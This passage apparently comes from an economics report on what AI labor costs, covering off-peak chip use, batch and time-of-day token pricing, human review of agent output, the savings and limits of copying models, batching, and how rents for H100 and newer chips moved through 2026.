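A chip that is busy at night may still do little work. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied a platform for AI agents with more than 10,000 chips. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but chip utilization fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. Monitoring software usually counts a chip as utilized whenever it is running anything, whether one request or twenty. If these figures were measured that way, each busy chip-hour at night handled only about a fifth as many requests as one by day. The comparison is rough because the request counts come from a sample, while the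 utilization figures cover the whole cluster, which may have had other work. Still, Patil's measurements in the first section showed that a token costs more when few requests arrive together, and counting only active hours would miss that added cost.

### What flexible hours sell for

Owners can use idle machines for work that nobody is waiting for. DeepSeek moves servers to research and training at night. *SageServe (2025)* describes a system that releases surplus machines as spot instances, which cloud companies rent out cheaply because they can take them back at short notice.

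Short gaps are harder to use, since loading a different model takes tens of seconds. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept urgent and non-urgent work on the same chips and paused the non-urgent work within a millisecond of a user's request. On 8,054 chips, this raised utilization by 34.6% and saved the equivalent of 2,170 chips. Users waited less than 5% longer for the first token. If the same chips do a third more work, each unit of work costs about a quarter less.

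Sellers pass some of this saving on to customers who can wait. The table lists prices per million output tokens from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Pricing* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The OpenAI prices are from September 2026.

| Model | Flexible | Standard or peak | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $20 | $40 | $80 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $25 | $50 | $100 |
| V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | $1.98 | $3.96 | none |

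Anthropic's customers get the discount by sending requests in a batch and collecting the results later. OpenAI charges the same half price for batches and for its Flex service, which OpenAI's *Flex processing* describes as slower and occasionally unavailable. DeepSeek's discount depends on the time of day.

At these prices, flexibility is worth a factor of two, less than half the supposed 4.4. The discount is also an imperfect measure of the value of idle hours. All three companies chose exactly 50%, which looks more like a convention than a calculated figure. Electricity is only about 6% of the cost of the example chip when it runs all year, so an owner with idle chips would gain from selling their time at far more than 50% off. Sellers may not go lower because they have other uses for the chips, such as training. Batches also let a seller run more requests together, which saves money at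 any hour.

A discount also doesn't mean that prices are low overall. Chen reported in *AI by night* that DeepSeek first offered up to 75% off between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. China time in February 2025, because daytime demand was straining its servers. When DeepSeek introduced the current scheme in August 2026, it raised all its prices. Rai (2026) reported in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that V4-Pro had previously cost $0.87 at any hour, so even the new off-peak price was more than double the old one.

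Time-of-day pricing is an exception to the rule that token buyers gain nothing directly from running around the clock. DeepSeek charges peak prices for seven hours a day from Monday to Friday, which are office hours in China, excluding the lunch break. A Chinese firm that spreads its use evenly over the week pays 40% less per token than one that uses the model only during peak hours. For a firm in New York, the peak falls at night, so running around the clock would raise its average price.

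Where prices are the same at all hours, running a rented agent for longer doesn't lower its hourly fee. Anthropic rents out hosted agents for $0.08 an hour plus tokens and charges only for the time they are running. Running one all year costs $701 in hourly fees and running it for 2,000 hours costs $160, which is the same rate per hour.

Long-running agents are also poorly suited to batch discounts, because each step depends on the previous step's result. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, an agent working on its own typically started a new request every 8.3 seconds. At that pace, a hundred steps take 14 minutes. If each step waited an hour in a batch queue, the same hundred steps would take more than four days. Anthropic offers no batch discount on its hosted agents.

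### Lessons from factory shifts

Economists have long asked why factories stand idle when they could run all night. Nikiforos (2012) reviews this work in *The (Normal) Rate of Capacity Utilization at the Firm Level* and notes that most firms leave their capital idle most of the time. Robin Marris, in *The Economics of Capital Utilisation* (1964), treated running hours as a choice a firm makes along with how many machines to buy and how many people to hire. Gordon Winston (1974) distinguished idleness caused by bad luck, such as a slump, from idleness the firm planned when it built the plant.

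A firm may plan for idle machines because night work costs more. Suppose it can meet its orders with one shift, paying K a year for machines and B in wages. With two shifts it needs only half the machines, but it has to pay the night shift a premium, a fraction a of the normal wage. The second shift saves K/2 and costs an extra a · B/2, so it pays only if

K > a · B

With a premium of 25%, the machines have to cost more than a quarter as much as the wages.

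In *Changing utilization of fixed capital*, Foss (1985) found that American factories ran about 25% more hours a week in 1976 than in 1929, mainly because they used more shifts. He linked the postwar part of this rise to production that relied more heavily on machines. Large computers ran very long hours because they were expensive, and he thought cheap small computers had weakened or even removed the incentive to run computers that long. The incentive to run AI chips around the clock could weaken in the same way if the hardware needed for an hour of work becomes cheap enough.

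A model needs no night premium, so this reason for idleness applies only if people have to check the output as it appears. In the GDPval test, review costs $13 per human-equivalent hour. If the work takes 0.2 chip-hours per human-equivalent hour and the example chip runs 2,000 hours a year, the chip's fixed cost is $1.47 per human-equivalent hour. A second shift would save 73 cents of that but add $1.63 in night pay for reviewers. At 3.6 chip-hours, it would save $13.21 for the same extra pay. Continuous operation with reviewers on duty therefore makes much more sense for work that needs a great deal of computing than for work that needs little. If the review can wait until morning, no night premium is needed.

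Winston's other main reason for planned idleness, that demand varies with the time of day, applies unchanged to AI. A pizzeria closes its kitchen after midnight because nobody is ordering, and would do so even if night labor were free. An AI system that answers customers' questions likewise sits idle when nobody is asking, but a research group with a long list of experiments can use AI labor at every hour.

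### How long agents work alone

Agents can now work for hours without help, but few tasks last that long. On the platform in Zheng and colleagues' study, half of the tasks that users started finished within 21 seconds, and 99% finished within 24.5 minutes. Tasks that started automatically were shorter and spread more evenly over the day. Most of the recurring ones belonged to groups that ran at least every half hour, so much of the night work was short jobs on a timer. To keep an agent busy from six in the evening until nine the next morning, a user would have to line up 37 tasks, even if each lasted 24.5 minutes.

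OpenAI's researchers are much heavier users. Before June 2026, their agents ran for fewer hours in total than the researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents were running 3.1 workdays for every human workday, as mentioned in the first section, or about 25 hours for every eight human hours. The investor Tomasz Tunguz took this as evidence that agents were running overnight. In *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (2026), he describes an engineer who supervises three shifts of machine time while awake for one.

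The figure fits that picture, but it fits three agents running side by side during office hours equally well, and OpenAI did not publish what time of day the agents ran. It reported that more researchers were running four or more agents at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) also reports that the heaviest 1% of users at the company regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day. A single agent can run for at most 24 hours a day, so parallel copies must account for much of the total.

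Tunguz also halves the assumed output of night hours because people often had to step in on longer tasks. That cut is too large, since OpenAI's figure for interventions covers only tasks that succeeded. The real difficulty is that an agent with a question at eight in the evening may have to wait until morning for an answer.

### The reviewer's working year

Suppose eight hours of an agent's running time need one hour of human review. A full-time reviewer who works 2,000 hours a year can then cover 16,000 agent-hours, which is 1.83 agents running around the clock or eight agents running only during office hours. The amount of work and the cost of review are the same either way. Running around the clock saves money only because the owner of the chips can buy fewer of them, and a firm that pays by the token doesn't get that saving.

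A reviewer who works 2,000 hours a year can keep 2,000 / (8,760 · s) agents running all year, where s is the hours of review needed per hour of running time. Faster agents have a larger s because they produce more work to check each hour. Review in GDPval cost 24% of the expert's pay, which is 0.24 hours of review per hour of human work if reviewers earn the same as experts. An agent that did five hours of human work per running hour would therefore need 1.2 hours of review for each hour it ran. One reviewer could support only 1,667 running hours a year, less than an employee works, and running the agent continuously would take more than five reviewers.

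A firm that inspects only one result in ten can keep ten times as many agents busy. But the calculation assumes that a reviewer can concentrate on agents' output for all 2,000 hours. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users find it exhausting to supervise several fast-moving agents at once.

### Finishing sooner

Running around the clock can be valuable even when it doesn't lower the cost per hour. If every step of a 400-hour project depends on the last, extra copies can't speed it up. The project takes ten weeks at 40 hours a week and about 17 days around the clock, with the same token bill. If each day gained is worth $200 to the firm, finishing earlier is worth about $10,700, or $27 per hour of work. Any wait for a reviewer reduces this gain.

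Some customers evidently pay to save time. Anthropic's fast mode costs twice the standard price and produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly. A customer who chooses it pays four times the batch price for the same tokens, so the firms that most want to finish early are the least likely to pay the discounted rates. A break-even calculation can best account for the time saved by adding its value to the human wage it compares with the cost of AI. This value differs from project to project and is zero for work that nobody is waiting for.

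## What does copying a model save, and what limits the saving?

Copying a model saves the cost of teaching another worker. Every new pharmacist spends years learning what other pharmacists already know, but each copy of a model trained to do the same work starts with all of that model's skills. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a developer could also copy a model partway through training. It could train one AI to the level of a chemistry degree, copy it, and then train each copy in a different branch of chemistry at the same time.

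Every copy still needs chips and electricity to work. The simplest cost formula keeps this running cost apart from the cost of development:

average cost per hour = D / N + m

D is again the development cost, N is the number of human-equivalent hours over which it is spread, and m is the computing cost of one more such hour.

The saving shrinks as N grows. If development costs $1 billion, doubling N from 100 million to 200 million hours cuts the development cost per hour from $10 to $5, while doubling it from 10 billion to 20 billion cuts that cost from 10 cents to 5. Once N passes D / m, running costs make up most of the total cost per hour, and further copying can cut that total by at most half. If the example chip runs all year and a human-equivalent hour takes 0.2 chip-hours, m is about 36 cents, and a $1 billion model reaches this point after 2.8 billion hours, a year's work for 1.4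 million full-time employees. The point comes much sooner when the work needs more computing. At 3.6 chip-hours, m is $6.44, and the model reaches it after a year's work for 78,000 employees.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that even an AI pharmacist would work enough hours to pay for its training. They noted that even midsized professions involve hundreds of millions of hours of work a year. They calculated that training a human-level model would cost between $7 million and $700 billion, even after a hundred-thousandfold fall in cost. The highest figure would add about $10 to the cost of each hour of work if one model did tens of billions of hours.

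A profession could pay for its own model over much of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range of training costs, but not at the top. Suppose pharmacists work 500 million hours a year and their model lasts five years. Adding $10 to the cost of each hour would then pay for $25 billion of training. If training cost $700 billion, it would add $280 an hour, so pharmacists would have to share most of the training cost with other professions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this by suggesting that developers might rarely train a model from scratch and would usually branch off from an existing one.

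### Systems for a single firm

A firm that builds a system only for itself spreads the cost over far fewer hours. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for computer vision, software that interprets images. Their "minimum viable scale" is the amount of work at which a system's average cost falls to that of human labor.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that spotted spoiled food could save about $14,000 a year in wages. At the prices they assume, running the model for the 600 hours a year that the bakers spend checking would cost only about $240. But they put the engineering at $1.765 million at the start, plus $243,000 a year for maintenance. Over five years, at their discount rate of 5%, about 45 such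 bakeries would have to share one system for the wage savings to cover the engineering.

To extend this to the whole economy, Svanberg and colleagues searched a US government database of occupations and found 420 tasks that computer vision might do. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a replacement would have to be, estimated what a system of that accuracy would cost, and compared this with what firms of different sizes pay workers for the task. Vision tasks made up 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming. For firms acting alone, only 23% of that pay was worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If one system did each task for the whole country, the share worth automating would rise to 88%, and sharing systems within an industry group would bring most of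 that gain.

Cheaper computing would help firms acting alone much less. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed free computing, free data and only a small engineering team, the 23% rose to 49%. Many tasks in small firms are worth less than even a small team costs. The sums at stake range from under $1,000 in some firms to over $100 million in others, so costs have to fall by the same factor again to bring in each further slice of the work. A technology with a large setup cost therefore has no single break-even date, because large firms break even years before small ones.

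The 2024 study assumed that a firm either automates a task completely or leaves it alone. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in a follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, in which firms can buy a less accurate system and keep people for the rest of the task. They surveyed 3,778 people with experience of the same 420 tasks and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to break the tasks into parts. They also ran experiments to measure how much a vision model improves with more examples, longer training and a larger size.

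The last improvements in accuracy were expensive. For sorting images into two classes, a small model could replace about 80% of the human work. A model 20 times as large, trained on four times as many examples for five times as many steps, raised that share only to 91%. For sorting into 500 classes, the same increases raised the share from 35% to 75%.

Li and colleagues found that firms acting alone would save 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, with 8.4 percentage points coming from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, since most firms are small. The saving would rise to 96.7% if each industry group shared one system per task, and to 99.6% if the whole economy did, nearly all of it from full automation. The 10.8% counts only the pay that a system saves, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 23%, which counts all the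 pay for any task that a system could do more cheaply.

These results suggest that sharing a system spreads its fixed cost and can also make it more accurate, because a developer with many customers can afford a larger D. A more accurate model leaves less work for people. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run. Their figures support this mainly where firms do not share systems, since 95.8% of vision pay goes to full automation when all firms share.

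General-purpose language models are already close to being fully shared, because one developer sells the same model to customers in every industry. Svanberg and colleagues expected sharing to develop more slowly for vision models, partly because signing up many small firms is expensive and partly because firms keep useful images to themselves. One manufacturer they studied wanted a system to recognize its own spare parts in customers' photographs, and no outside developer was likely to have enough pictures of those parts. Svanberg and colleagues thought language skills would carry over between firms more easily.

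A firm that buys tokens may still have to pay someone to connect the model to its records and maintain the connection. The smallest engineering budget in the 2024 study is $165,000 at the start and $123,000 a year after that, or about $159,000 a year over five years. This expense adds $1.59 an hour for a firm with 100,000 hours of suitable work a year, and $265 an hour for the bakery. AI agents that write code have probably made this engineering cheaper since then, but each firm can still spread the cost only over its own hours.

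Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, put a similar calculation into a general model of when an organization should give a task to AI:

cost per deployment = T / n + M + c

T is the training cost, n the number of deployments, M the operating cost, and c a cost that rises with the capability required, all per unit of time. The total also includes a penalty for the risk of errors, legal trouble and damage to the organization's reputation. Under this model, the organization should choose AI if the total is lower than the same total for a person, whose pay rises with skill.

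Only the training cost per deployment, T / n, falls as deployments increase. If training costs $1 million a year and there are 1,000 deployments, each deployment's share is $1,000. Doubling the number of deployments saves $500 per deployment, but a risk penalty of $5,000 would not change. The cost model is purely theoretical and takes the number of deployments as given. It also leaves out any extra training needed for a more capable system, which was a large cost in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

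### How long a model stays on sale

The hours a model works also depend on how soon something better replaces it. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a vision system lasts five years, based on official US depreciation rates for custom software. They also tried two and ten years, but engineering and data costs affected their results more than the system's lifespan did.

Leading language models can be replaced much sooner. OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had a cheaper successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and does a billion hours of work a year. Development adds 20 cents to the cost of each hour if the model stays on sale for five years, $1 if it stays on sale for one year, and $4 if it stays on sale for three months.

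A developer with enough chips can make up for a model's short period of use by running more copies. To lower the $4 to $1, the model would have to do a billion hours of work in three months, as much as 457,000 people could do working day and night. That would require about 91,000 chips at 0.2 chip-hours per human-equivalent hour, or more than 1.6 million at 3.6.

The $4 is probably too high, because some of what the developer spent on the old model is still useful for the new one. The successor can use the same data and methods, and sometimes starts from the same weights. The final training run accounted for less than a quarter of research computing at three developers (see the first section). Suppose a quarter of the $1 billion is useful only for a model that sells for three months, while the rest stays useful for three years. Development then adds $1.25 an hour. The figure falls further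 if some customers keep using the old model.

When a developer releases models continually, forecasters may find it easier to divide its development spending for a year by the hours of work it sells that year. They then don't have to guess how long each model will be in use. However, this method overstates the development cost per hour when sales are growing quickly, because some of this year's spending supports next year's larger sales.

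### Many requests, one reading of the weights

Running many copies at once can also lower m. After a chip reads one of the model's weights from memory, it can use that weight for many requests at the same time, a technique called batching. Dozens or hundreds of copies can therefore share a chip, each with its own conversation.

*Inference economics of language models* starts with the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and handles short texts. If b requests share the chip, the time for one step, in which each request gets one token, is the larger of two quantities:

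reading time = size of the weights / memory speed

arithmetic time = 2 × number of parameters × b / arithmetic speed

Reading time does not depend on the number of requests, b, so adding requests does not slow any of them down until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. With two bytes per parameter and the paper's figures for the speeds an H100 sustains in practice, this happens at about 283 requests. Adding more requests after that slows each one and no longer lowers the cost per token.

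For a model with 8 billion parameters, reading the weights takes about 6.5 milliseconds. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, processing one request at a time costs about $3.60 per million tokens. Processing 283 requests together lowers the cost to about 1.3 cents per million tokens without slowing any of them down.

Real servers don't do nearly this well. The chip can read the weights once for many requests, but it has to read each conversation's text separately. Large models run on several chips, which send each other more data as the number of requests grows. So serving more requests together usually makes each one slower, and the operator has to choose between speed and cost. The paper estimates the fastest possible speed for several models, and the speed at which it would make sense to sell them if customers care a great deal about speed.

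| Model | Fastest tokens per second | Tokens per second as sold | Requests together | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 107 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 61 | 58 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 116 | 247 | $1.10 |

The figures are for H100s at $2 an hour. Even for customers who value speed highly, each model runs at only 50% to 57% of its fastest speed, because fewer requests can share the chips at higher speeds.

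Some models need larger batches before batching saves much. DeepSeek-V3 divides many of its weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. If a model uses one in 32, processing one request alone requires reading about 3% of the expert weights, but processing 32 together requires reading about 64%, since they mostly need different experts. Batching 32 requests therefore reduces the expert weights read per token by only 36%, compared with a 97% reduction in weights read for a model that uses all its weights for every token. With 247 requests, the reduction for the expert model reaches 87%.

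Measured savings are also smaller than perfect sharing would give. Patil cites a test by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 requests at a time to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, compared with a factor of 6 under perfect sharing. Patil adds that the test did not cover the steepest savings, which come with the first few requests.

### When more copies get less done

The thousandth copy may cost no more than the first and still contribute much less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders illustrate this with AI chefs learning to make soufflés. A hundred copies can try a hundred ratios of ingredients at once. But if each attempt should build on the one before, copies baking at the same time will all use the same bad recipe.

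Growth economists often represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. If the power is 0.5, a hundred copies make ten times as much progress as one, so each unit of progress costs ten times as much. The right power is hard to measure and surely differs between projects. In the METR contest described in the first section, agents gave worse value than people at budgets above $3,000, though they may have run out of good ideas rather than duplicated each other's work.

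In AI research, copies also compete with experiments for chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times as much computing would make the program perhaps five times faster. At that rate, speed grows as computing raised to a power of about 0.7, and each unit of progress takes twice as much computing. By the article's very rough guess, labs use 60% of their computing to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. The article argues that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best people, a lab should run no copies and use the chips for experiments.

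This argument is much stronger against a million copies than against a thousand. Suppose a company with 480,000 H100s, the number in Epoch AI's estimate, uses 48,000 of them for experiments. At 0.2 chip-hours per human-equivalent hour, a thousand copies working at human speed would need 200 chips, or 0.4% of those 48,000. At 3.6 chip-hours, they would need 3,600 chips, or 7.5%. A million copies would need 200,000 chips even at the lower figure, over four times as many as the company uses for experiments.

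OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, so the company evidently finds some copies worthwhile. Agents that write code or analyze results are useful even if their research ideas are ordinary. But research with agents still requires experiments, which usually made up most of the cost in METR's contest, so a lab that doubled its agents without adding chips for experiments might gain little.

### What copying could do to wages

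When every chip is busy, running another copy costs the owner whatever another customer would pay for the chip. The example chip costs its owner $1.79 an hour if it runs all year. If another customer would pay $5 an hour, the owner gives up that $5 by using the chip for a copy. At 0.2 chip-hours per human-equivalent hour, this raises the running cost from 36 cents to $1 per human-equivalent hour. Chip rents rose in 2026, as the next section describes.

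Robin Hanson has long argued, in work on brain emulations, that copying would drive wages down to about the cost of hardware. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, someone can profit by making another. More copies then compete for the same work until the wage falls to the cost of running one, and people who do that work can't earn more than that.

The argument assumes that copies can replace each other and the people they compete with, that manufacturers can keep making hardware at about the same cost, and that nobody restricts copying. A developer that alone holds a model's weights could limit the supply of copies and charge more. The limit on wages also matters only if hardware is cheap enough. If the example chip runs all year and a human-equivalent hour takes 0.2 chip-hours, wages would fall to about 36 cents an hour. For a brain emulation that costs $4,000 an hour, as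 in the second section's estimate, the limit is far above almost anyone's pay.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a related result without assuming that hardware costs stay constant. He assumes that AI eventually becomes able to do all valuable work, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of computing, and that the total amount of computing keeps growing without limit. He also assumes competitive markets and includes no separate development cost, which amounts to assuming the full benefit of copying.

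Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, with energy production and logistics as possible examples. AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, because the number of people is limited and the amount of computing is not. At that point, a person who does an hour of such work frees the computing that AI would have used for it, and competition sets the person's wage at what that computing could produce elsewhere:

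wage = computing needed to replace the person's work × value of a unit of computing

The first term refers to whichever of the person's possible tasks would take the most computing to replace. Other work, perhaps including crafts or hospitality, might still be done only by people. People who do this work earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate it.

In this model, wages don't fall to zero, and on average they end up higher than before AI could do everything. But they stop rising with the economy, so labor's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo shows that this share can't exceed the computing needed to replace all human work, divided by the sum of that amount and the computing that exists.

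This limit may take a long time to have any effect. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second, which is now too low, since the 480,000 H100s in Epoch AI's estimate would supply nearly half of it. If the true figure is ten times higher, and replacing each of 8 billion people takes 10^15 operations a second, the lowest figure he uses, labor's share could still be as high as 99.9%. If computing capacity then doubled every year, the limit would take almost ten years to fall to 50%.

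Hanson and Restrepo both tie the wage to the price of the computing that could replace a person, but they differ on what sets that price. For Hanson it is the cost of making more hardware, and for Restrepo it is what existing computing can earn. The difference matters for break-even dates, which are usually calculated as if wages and chip prices were independent. At 0.2 chip-hours per human-equivalent hour, computing costs as much as a $50 hourly wage only if a chip rents for $250 an hour. Chips rent for far less, so firms have a reason to move work to AI wherever it is good enough. As they do, wages for that work may fall, chip rents may rise, or both. The faster manufacturers can add chips, the more of the adjustment comes from falling wages rather than rising rents.

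## How have prices for rented computing and for tokens moved?

The rent for a chip fell from 2023 until late 2025 but has risen a good deal since, although forecasters of AI labor costs usually assume that computing gets cheaper every year. The price of the tokens needed for a given piece of work has fallen much faster than chip rents ever did. Using one trend in place of the other can make a forecast wrong by years.

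### Cheaper clouds, 2006 to 2016

Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in 2006. By 2013, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were cutting prices for virtual machines (slices of a computer that customers use like a whole one) about every six months, according to Channel Futures' *As Cloud Competitors Keep Cutting Prices*.

List prices can understate how much prices have fallen, because a company may replace an old machine with a faster one and charge the same. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore tries to measure "pure" price change, which excludes changes in quality. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2017) made this adjustment for Amazon's basic services from 2009 to 2016 and found that processing became about 7% cheaper a year, databases 11% and storage 17%. Over the whole period, the price of processing fell by about half and the price of storage by 70%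 to 80%, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing Co Invention for the Masses* (2020).

NBER's *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018) describes modest cuts in cloud prices before 2014 and double-digit annual falls from 2014 to 2016, when Microsoft and Google were competing harder with Amazon. The pace therefore depended on competition between sellers as well as on better hardware. Even at AI Impacts' slowest estimate of hardware progress, 16% more computing per dollar each year, prices would fall by 14% a year, twice as fast as Amazon's processing prices fell.

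The published version of *The Rise of Cloud Computing* suggests that cloud companies may also have kept their equipment busier than firms did when they owned such machines themselves. These savings eventually run out, because a machine that is already busy most of the day can't get much busier. Still, after a decade of price cuts, it was natural to expect renting a computer to be cheaper the next year. That expectation held for AI chips until October 2025.

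### The H100 since 2023

The lowest cloud price Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could find for an H100 in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour. Cheah (2024), in *$2 H100s*, recalled prices of about $8 in 2023 and found seven resale markets charging less than $2 by October 2024. Cheah's figures suggest a fall of three quarters in little more than a year, but they compare scarce new chips with capacity that earlier renters were trying to get rid of.

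SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives separate histories for different kinds of price. The composite index averages prices from many sellers, with the most weight on the largest clouds. On-demand prices are for renting by the hour with no commitment. The one-year column shows the price range for the middle half of contracts.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
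|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | n/a | n/a | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | n/a | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | n/a | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

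When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found a price of $4.76, customers who signed for a year were already paying around $3. By the end of 2024 they were paying about $2, a drop of a third rather than three quarters. The contract price reached its low of $1.70 in October 2025.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that a one-year H100 contract cost $2.35 an hour by March 2026, almost 40% more than in October 2025. Some customers were renewing at the rate they had first signed two or three years earlier. Most of the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, reached data centers. Rents rose instead because demand grew quickly as people used more AI agents, image and video generators, and openly available models. Contract prices for some kinds of memory also rose to four or five times their level a year earlier, server makers raised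 prices by more than their costs had gone up, and some cloud companies put off buying.

Rents rose further over the following months. On an index run by Ornn, a platform for trading computing, an H100 cost $2.69 an hour in early August and $3.28 on September 7, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (Jeong, 2026). Jeong cautioned that the price had swung between about $2.50 and more than $3 within those 30 days. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 on November 28.

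Rents for newer chips rose more steeply. Tunguz reports that the B200, a Blackwell chip, went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April on Ornn's index. By September 7 it cost $6.75, and EconoTimes put it at $9.52 in late November. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (2026) reports a slower rise, using figures from the data company Silicon Data. They show the B200's short-term rent up 28% between May and November, one-year contracts up 22% and two-year contracts up 14%.

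The rise may now be ending. On November 30, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers in the preceding weeks. EconoTimes' figures from two days earlier only partly fit this. The rent for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had fallen 5.7% in a week to $10.85, but rents for the H100, the B200 and the H200 (an H100 with more memory) had all risen. A few weeks of mixed prices are not enough to establish a new trend.

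### Why price trackers disagree

In mid-October 2026, one index put the price of renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) explains that the index is based on completed rentals at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI chips). It gives larger rentals more weight. The median came from 36 listings by 34 sellers, so a small seller's listing counted as much as a large one's. We should expect the index to be lower, because big customers negotiate discounts and nobody has to rent at an advertised price.

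Advertised prices also change late. According to SemiAnalysis, a company that rents chips on demand usually keeps its price the same for months and changes it only when too many chips are idle or none are left. On-demand prices stayed at $2.20 to $3.00 through January 2026, and by February there was nothing left to rent. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite index fell by about 1% while one-year contract prices rose by 38%, so someone who watched only the composite would have missed the shortage.

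Rental prices vary widely at any given time. In July 2026, IntuitionLabs (2026) found H100s renting for $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces and $12.29 at the largest clouds. A large cloud's price may include faster connections between chips, better support and more reliable service, which an hourly figure doesn't show. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) quotes an analyst who blames the same problem in China on inconsistent hardware, scattered deals and secret prices.

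Computing also rents for more on short contracts than on long ones. Cape Fear Advisors, which analyzes AI data-center deals, reports in *Adding It Up* (2026) that customers pay about $40 million a year per megawatt of AI computing on contracts of three to six months, and $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can run about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which would make the price about $9.50 per chip-hour on the short contracts and $2.30 to $4.45 on the five-year ones. Some of the gap may come from when the contracts were signed, since customers who signed before the shortage got lower prices.

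But a longer commitment doesn't always bring a discount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some firms were paying more than the current on-demand rate to be sure of having chips later.

### Which rental price to use

A one-year contract price is usually the best measure of the current cost of computing. Most rental spending is on contracts, and SemiAnalysis finds that the one-year price responds fastest when chips become scarce. Large AI developers mostly sign for four or five years, so their average cost follows market prices slowly. An estimate of what such a developer pays today should use prices from the years when it signed its contracts.

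A contract price is the cost of a useful hour only if the customer uses the chip nearly all the time. In January 2026, the midpoint price for a one-year contract was about $1.78 an hour, against $2.60 on demand. The contract customer pays for all 8,760 hours in the year, so the contract was cheaper only for someone with more than about 6,000 hours of work. A firm that used the chip for an employee's 2,000 hours would have paid $7.77 per useful hour on the contract. The on-demand price is therefore the relevant one for a small firm with occasional work, provided chips are available at that price.

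Prices for interruptible (spot) instances are a poor basis for a long-run forecast because they are normally low but can rise sharply in a shortage. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for interruptible B200s.

The choice of price matters more when the work needs more computing. At 0.2 chip-hours per human-equivalent hour, October's two H100 prices give costs of 55 and 71 cents, a small difference next to a $50 wage. At 3.6 chip-hours they give $9.86 and $12.71, and the range that IntuitionLabs found, from $1.38 to $12.29, gives $5 to $44. Comparing different kinds of price from different dates is a more serious mistake. Going from Cheah's $8 for 2023 to the $1.70 contract price of October 2025 gives a fall of almost 80%, while contract prices alone fell by about 44%.

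### The falling price of a fixed ability

H100 rents track the price of using the same machine from year to year. The closest equivalent for tokens is the lowest cost, using any model, of reaching a fixed level of ability, such as a given test score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) estimated that this cost falls "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year.

The estimate was part of a reply to Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI costs. Ord had argued that recent models improve mainly by producing longer outputs, which makes each use more expensive. Epoch AI agreed that this makes new abilities expensive at first. But Ord had compared models that were each the best available on release, which leaves out how quickly the same ability later gets cheaper. In Epoch AI's example, rebuilding the website of a complex economic model might cost $50,000 with the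 first AI able to do it. At the fastest rate, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

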